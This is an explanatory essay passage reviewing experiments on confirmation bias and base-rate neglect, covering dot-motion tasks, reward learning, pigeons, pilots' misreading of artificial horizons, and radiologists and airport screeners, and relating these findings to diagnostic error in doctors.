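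Even if a model can learn a bias from text alone, human bias may have started elsewhere. If perception or learning from reward made people biased, a model could learn the bias from their writing without sharing its original cause. Reading can mislead doctors, as it did the residents who read a Wikipedia entry and then misdiagnosed similar cases. But the entry gave them a particular diagnosis to think of, and the experiment does not show that reading had taught them to be swayed by whatever came easily to mind.

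## Do the same biases appear without language?

Researchers can test whether confirmation bias needs argument by asking people to judge which way a cloud of dots is drifting, a task that gives them no opinion to defend and nobody to persuade. Participants still read instructions and can say "left" to themselves, whereas experiments on animals remove language completely.

### Two clouds of dots

In *Confirmation bias through selective overweighting of choice-consistent evidence*, Talluri, Urai and colleagues (2018) showed people two clouds of dots, one after the other, for three-quarters of a second each. In each cloud, about 18% of the dots drifted in one direction while the rest jumped at random. After the first cloud, participants pressed a button to report whether the drift was clockwise or anticlockwise of a marked line. The researchers chose the second cloud's direction almost independently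 of the first. After seeing both clouds, participants turned the line to show their average direction.

Both clouds deserve equal weight, whatever the participant answered in between. The researchers estimated the weights people actually used by fitting this equation to their answers:

estimate = *w*₁ × first direction + *w*₂ × second direction + random error.

The researchers fitted the model separately to trials on which the second cloud drifted to the side the participant had chosen and trials on which it drifted to the other side. The second cloud counted for more than the first when it agreed with the participant's choice, and for less when it disagreed.

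In an invented example, a participant gives the first cloud a weight of 0.5 and the second a weight of 0.6 if it agrees with the first or 0.4 if it disagrees. The first cloud drifts 10° clockwise, and the participant answers "clockwise". If the second drifts 20° clockwise, the true average is 15° clockwise and the estimate is 17°. If it drifts 20° anticlockwise, the true average is 5° anticlockwise and the estimate is 3°. Both estimates are 2° too far clockwise, the direction of the participant's first answer.

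Participants were better at telling a 10° drift from a 20° drift on the side they had chosen. Two simpler explanations would not produce this improvement, though both would push estimates towards the first answer. One is that a participant's perception leaned clockwise throughout the trial and so affected both answers. The other is that pressing the button added a fixed amount to the later estimate. The change in weight also followed the participant's answer more closely than the first cloud's true direction, so it seems to come from committing to an answer.

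The main result comes from only ten people, because Talluri and colleagues excluded two who did not finish and four whose estimates barely tracked the dots. But each of the ten completed 11 sessions, and the same pattern appeared in 21 other people who averaged numbers. Those 21 saw eight two-digit numbers, judged whether the mean was above 50, saw eight more, and estimated the mean of all 16.

Luu and Stocker (2018), in *Post-decision biases reveal a self-consistency principle in perceptual inference*, propose instead that people adjust what they perceive to keep it consistent with the judgment they have just made. They tested this on judgments of a single image. When Talluri and colleagues extended the idea to a second cloud, it reproduced the change in sensitivity but predicted the estimates less well.

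People also favour evidence for a side that was only suggested to them. In *Confirmation bias through selective readout of information encoded in human parietal cortex*, Park, Arazi and colleagues (2025) had 30 people watch 12 small discs appear one after another and estimate the centre around which they were scattered. Halfway through, participants either judged whether the centre lay to the left or right, or received a cue to the side that was correct 75% of the time. Discs on the favoured side then had more influence on the final estimate, especially the first two after the judgment or cue. The effect was stronger after the participant's own judgment than after a cue, even though in the trials analysed the judgments were correct 59% of the time and the cues 67%.

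### Confidence

In *Confidence drives a neural confirmation bias*, Rollwage, Loosen and colleagues (2020) asked people to judge whether a cloud of dots was moving left or right, rate their confidence, and judge again after seeing a second cloud. The second cloud always moved in the same direction as the first, so anyone who had made a mistake received evidence against it.

The researchers raised confidence without raising accuracy by making more dots move in both directions at once. In their first study, of 28 people, this raised average confidence by only about 2.4 percentage points. But the people whose confidence rose most also tended to show the largest drop in how often they changed their minds (a correlation of −0.69).

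Psychologists usually model such judgments as a running total of noisy evidence that stops when it reaches a boundary for "left" or one for "right". Confidence in the first answer could start the second total nearer that answer's boundary, which is reasonable because strong early evidence should still count. It could also bias the second total by changing how far the same dots move it, depending on whether they agree with the first answer. Rollwage and colleagues found both effects, and the second was larger. In brain recordings from 25 more people, the signal that tracked the growing evidence hardly responded to dots that contradicted a confident answer.

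In this design, participants saw contradicting dots only after a wrong first answer, so a lapse in attention might have caused both the wrong answer and poor processing of the second cloud. But lapses would normally come with low confidence, and the effect was strongest when confidence was high. The dot experiment by Talluri and colleagues avoids the problem because its second cloud could also contradict a correct answer.

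### Counting the same evidence twice

Lange, Chattoraj and colleagues (2021), in *A confirmation bias in perceptual decision-making due to hierarchical approximate inference*, explain how a system that aims only at accuracy could develop confirmation bias. The brain has to interpret each unclear image before using it as evidence, and that interpretation depends partly on what it already believes.

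Suppose a person must decide whether a series of images slants mostly left or right, and the first image favours left by odds of 2:1. The second image is so blurred that it favours neither. Given what the person already believes, it probably slants left too, by 2:1. This is a sensible guess, but it contains no new evidence. An exact reasoner would divide its earlier belief out of the guess and stay at 2:1. A reasoner that skipped this step would multiply the odds again and reach 4:1, then 16:1 after a third blurred image. A reasoner that removed only part of its earlier belief would also drift towards left, but more slowly.

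In the simulations, early evidence influenced everything that followed, and reasoners with limited computing capacity removed too little of that influence. They therefore gave early evidence too much weight. The bias disappeared as their capacity grew.

If this explanation is right, the bias should be strong when single images are unclear but nearly all show the same thing, because a belief about the whole series then helps predict the next image. It should be weak when each image is clear but the images vary. Lange and colleagues tested this on 12 people who watched series of ten slanted patterns, each lasting 83 milliseconds. When the patterns were unclear but consistent, early ones counted at least as much as later ones. When the patterns were clear but mixed, later ones counted at least as much as early ones. All 12 people shifted in the predicted direction, and the shift was statistically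 significant for nine of them individually.

People might also favour early evidence because they make up their minds and stop looking. When the researchers fitted a model that allowed for both explanations, self-reinforcing beliefs accounted for nearly all of the extra weight people gave to early evidence.

Many diagnoses resemble the unclear but consistent series, because each symptom is vague and a single illness usually causes them all. If the account applies to doctors, vague symptoms should bring out the bias more than clear but conflicting test results do.

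### Learning from wins and losses

Professionals also learn from the results of their actions, and this learning can be biased. Palminteri, Lefebvre and colleagues (2017), in *Confirmation bias in human reinforcement learning*, had people choose repeatedly between two symbols, each of which won or lost a point with some fixed probability. Twenty people saw only the result of their choice, while another 20 also saw what the other symbol would have brought.

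In the usual model of such learning, a person keeps a value for each symbol and updates it after each result:

new value = old value + learning rate × (result − old value).

An unbiased learner uses the same learning rate for every result. The participants' choices fitted a model with two rates, a higher one for results that supported their choice (a win for the chosen symbol or a loss for the rejected one) and a lower one for results that went against it. The second group's results ruled out a general preference for good news, which could have explained the first group's results. People who simply learned more from wins would have learned more when the rejected symbol won than when it lost, but the second group learned less.

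Take rates of 0.5 for supporting results and 0.2 for opposing ones, which Sugawara and Katahira (2021), in *Dissociation between asymmetric value updating and perseverance in human reinforcement learning*, used in simulations. A symbol starts with a value of 0. The person chooses it and wins a point, then chooses it again and loses one:

- after the win, 0 + 0.5 × (1 − 0) = 0.5;
- after the loss, 0.5 + 0.2 × (−1 − 0.5) = 0.2.

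After one win and one loss, the symbol's learned value is still higher than it was at the start. A learner with a single rate of 0.35 for wins and losses would have ended at about −0.12.

More experience does not remove the error. If a symbol wins half the time, its true value is 0. The biased learner's value *Q* settles where the average gain from wins balances the average loss from losses:

0.5 × 0.5 × (1 − *Q*) = 0.5 × 0.2 × (1 + *Q*), and so *Q* = 0.3 / 0.7 ≈ 0.43.

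The value will fluctuate around 0.43 no matter how many times the person chooses the symbol. A learner like this could get clear feedback on ten thousand cases and still overrate a familiar choice.

The bias did no harm in the experiments while the odds stayed the same. But in one condition the better symbol became the worse one after 12 trials, and the more biased participants then made fewer correct choices than the others. Plan continuation bias is likewise dangerous when a choice that used to be right no longer is.

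### Why the bias can be useful

Suppose that one symbol wins 75% of the time and another 25%. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, their true values are 0.5 and −0.5. A biased learner who has settled on the better symbol, and sees both results, will value them at about 0.76 and −0.76. These values are wrong, but the gap between them is about 1.5 instead of 1. People do not always pick the option they value more, and a wider gap makes such slips less likely. Under a common formula for erratic choice, 1 / (1 + e^(−2 × gap)), the learner picks the better symbol 96% of the time instead of 88%.

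The calculation assumes that the learner has settled on the right symbol, but a biased learner can also settle on the wrong one. *Moderate confirmation bias enhances decision-making in groups of reinforcement-learning agents* finds that a moderate bias benefits simulated groups too. Rollwage and colleagues point out that, outside simulations, a bias against contradicting evidence could also help when much of that evidence is misleading.

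### The habit objection

Someone who tends to repeat their last choice will often choose a symbol again after it has lost. A model that does not allow for habit will treat this as a failure to learn from the loss. Sugawara and Katahira simulated learners who had a habit but no bias, and the standard analysis found a bias in them. They then tested 143 people online on each version of the task. The standard analysis found the bias again, but it disappeared once the model included habit. When they reanalysed two older datasets, the bias remained in only one.

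*Choice-confirmation bias and gradual perseveration in human reinforcement learning* (2022) applied the same correction to nine experiments with 363 people. The bias shrank but remained significant overall. In *Learning asymmetry or perseveration?*, Vidal-Perez, Dolan and Moran have since shown that even a model that includes both processes can misidentify habit as bias, particularly when each person completes few trials. When they used a test that allows for this, some earlier findings no longer held up, but the effect across ten experiments did. The bias in learning from reward is therefore probably real but smaller than the first studies suggested.

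Habit can also keep a pilot on an approach or a doctor on a treatment, and it doesn't require language either. But it is not confirmation bias, because a person acting from habit gives no extra weight to good news. Better feedback might be less effective at changing a habit than at correcting a misjudged value.

### Animals

*The computational roots of positivity and confirmation biases in reinforcement learning*, a review, reports that learning rates generally show the same imbalance across species. Individual experiments give less clear results. In *A reinforcement learning model with choice traces for a progressive ratio schedule*, mice pressing levers for food had a learning rate about 1.6 times as high after a reward as after none, but a model with equal rates explained their behaviour about as well. *Neural responses in macaque prefrontal cortex are linked to strategic exploration*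 found that monkeys repeated their choices too often, and that seeing the result of the rejected option helped offset this. Habit could explain much of what these animals did, as it could for the human participants.

The evidence from base-rate experiments with pigeons is clearer. In Goodie and Fantino's experiment, students saw one of two colours and then chose between the two. They neglected base rates at first. In an earlier experiment of this kind, also from Fantino's laboratory, pigeons had made close to the best possible choices.

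Fantino suspected that people pick blue when they see blue because they have spent their lives matching like with like. He and Goodie replaced the coloured cue with a line, which matched neither colour, and the students no longer neglected the base rate. Then he and two colleagues trained pigeons for a long time to pick the colour that matched the cue, rewarding them with food, to see whether they would make the same mistake as people. When the base rates later mattered, these pigeons neglected them.

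Base-rate neglect therefore does not require language. The pigeons acquired it by learning to trust a cue, and doctors learn to trust positive tests in a similar way, though partly from books.

### Pilots and the artificial horizon

A pilot flying in cloud relies on the artificial horizon, an instrument that shows which way the aircraft is tilting. On most aircraft, the instrument's aeroplane symbol stays still while the horizon line tilts behind it, and a hurried pilot may steer the line as if it were the aircraft. In several accidents, including the crash of Kenya Airways flight 507 in 2007, the pilot rolled the aircraft the wrong way.

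The inner ear can cause such mistakes because it does not detect slow rolls. If an aircraft tilts gradually to the left and then rolls quickly part of the way back, the pilot feels only the second movement and believes the aircraft is tilting right. Pilots call this "the leans". Van den Hoed, Landman and colleagues (2020) reproduced it with 18 airline pilots in *Leans Illusion in Hexapod Simulator Facilitates Erroneous Responses to Artificial Horizon*. While a pilot did another task, the simulator tilted too slowly for the pilot to notice. The screens went black, an alarm sounded, and the simulator rolled quickly back to level. The artificial horizon then appeared, and the pilot had to level the aircraft immediately.

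| What the pilot felt | What the display showed | Turned the wrong way |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | A 30° tilt | 6.9% |
| A quick roll | A 30° tilt in the opposite direction | 19.4% |
| A quick roll | Level flight | 0% |

The pilots read the display, but what they had felt made them misread it. The last row shows that they were not simply following their bodies, since they would then have moved the controls when the display showed level flight. Their expectation was reasonable, because the roll matched the display in most of the other runs. They had to react at once, and they quickly corrected their mistakes.

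Flying hours made no visible difference. Pilots with fewer than 5,000 hours made six errors in 32 runs against a misleading roll, and those with more than 10,000 hours made eight in 40. But non-pilots made such errors 58% to 75% of the time in related experiments, so something in a pilot's training or early experience probably helps. Pilots improved quickly with practice in the simulator. Seven of the 18 erred the first time they felt a misleading roll, and none did the fourth time. In an ordinary career, a pilot seldom meets the illusion four times in an hour or two and sees the mistake each time. Nobody has shown how long the improvement lasts.

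Flying can also bias perception. Zhang, Tan and Mu (2023), in *Flying enhances viewing from above bias on ambiguous visual stimuli*, showed pilot cadets a walking figure made of dots, which viewers can see either from above or from below. Cadets who had just flown were more likely to see it from above than cadets who had rested for two days. Airline pilots with an average of 9,433 flight hours leaned the same way after at least two weeks on the ground, but the analysis included only 13 of them and the difference could be due to chance.

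### The previous X-ray and the rare target

The last image a radiologist looked at affects how they see the next. Mauro Manassi, David Whitney and colleagues (2021) asked radiologists to judge the shapes of simulated lesions on real X-rays. On average, their judgments shifted 13% of the way towards the shape in the previous image. Untrained people showed a similar shift, so training had not removed it. This tendency is probably useful in everyday life, where an object seldom changes shape from one second to the next, but it causes errors in reading X-rays because consecutive images usually belong to different patients.

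People who search images for dangers also miss a larger share of them when dangers are rare. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2013) tested 125 newly trained airport screeners on simulated bags. They found a larger share of the threats when half the bags contained one than when 5% or fewer did. After a short run of bags with frequent threats and feedback, the screeners performed better when threats became rare again.

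The effect occurs in hospitals too. Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of a screening service over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later reviewed the same images in a session where half the cases had cancer, they missed 12%. They knew that the second session was a test, which may have made them more careful, but everyone in the airport experiment knew they were being tested, and the effect there was in the same direction.

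This is the opposite of neglecting base rates. Suppose that a faint shape is ten times as likely to appear in a bag with a weapon as in one without. If half of all bags contain weapons, a bag with the shape has a 91% chance of containing one. If only one in 50 does, the chance is 17%, so a screener who uses base rates should be less inclined to see a weapon.

The screener's mistake is to leave a bag unopened because a weapon is unlikely, without considering how much worse it is to miss one than to search needlessly. If a miss is 100 times as bad, the screener should open the bag when the probability of a weapon is 17%, or even 2%.

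### Are these the same biases as in diagnosis?

The missed cancers are the easiest to separate from errors in diagnosis. In written problems, doctors act as if the disease were more common than it is, but when reading mammograms they miss cancers because the disease is rare. The same radiologist could do both, since reading a percentage and seeing normal mammograms all day are different ways of learning a base rate. The pigeon results fit this explanation, because the pigeons also used frequencies they had experienced until their training taught them to rely on the cue.

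The drift between X-rays probably bears only a superficial resemblance to availability bias. The drift concerned the shape of the last image or two, while residents misdiagnosed cases six hours after reading about a disease. Radiologists' training also did not protect them from the drift, whereas knowledge did protect residents from the influence of the recent diagnosis.

The dot experiments come closest to diagnosis, because in both a person commits to an answer early and then gives too little weight to evidence against it. The pilots' misreading of the horizon is somewhat similar, although their expectation came from the inner ear and they had not committed to an answer. *Humans actively sample evidence to support prior beliefs* found biased search with simple images too, with people looking for more information about the option they had already chosen. Rollwage and colleagues cite evidence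 that how people process dots after a decision predicts their attitudes on political issues, which suggests that the two have something in common.

None of these experiments gave the same doctors both the dots and a set of misleading cases, which would be a more direct test. If one mechanism produced both errors, the doctors who most discounted contradicting dots should also be the ones who stuck with a wrong diagnosis, after controlling for medical knowledge.

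In brain recordings from the experiment by Park and colleagues, signals from the parietal cortex, towards the back of the brain, registered the position of a contradicting disc as precisely as that of an agreeing one. The contradicting position had less effect on the answer, however. If the brain keeps the information, a person could in principle go back and use it, as the medical residents may have done when they listed the findings against their own diagnosis. But the residents could also reread the case, and rereading may have helped them more than anything their brains had kept.
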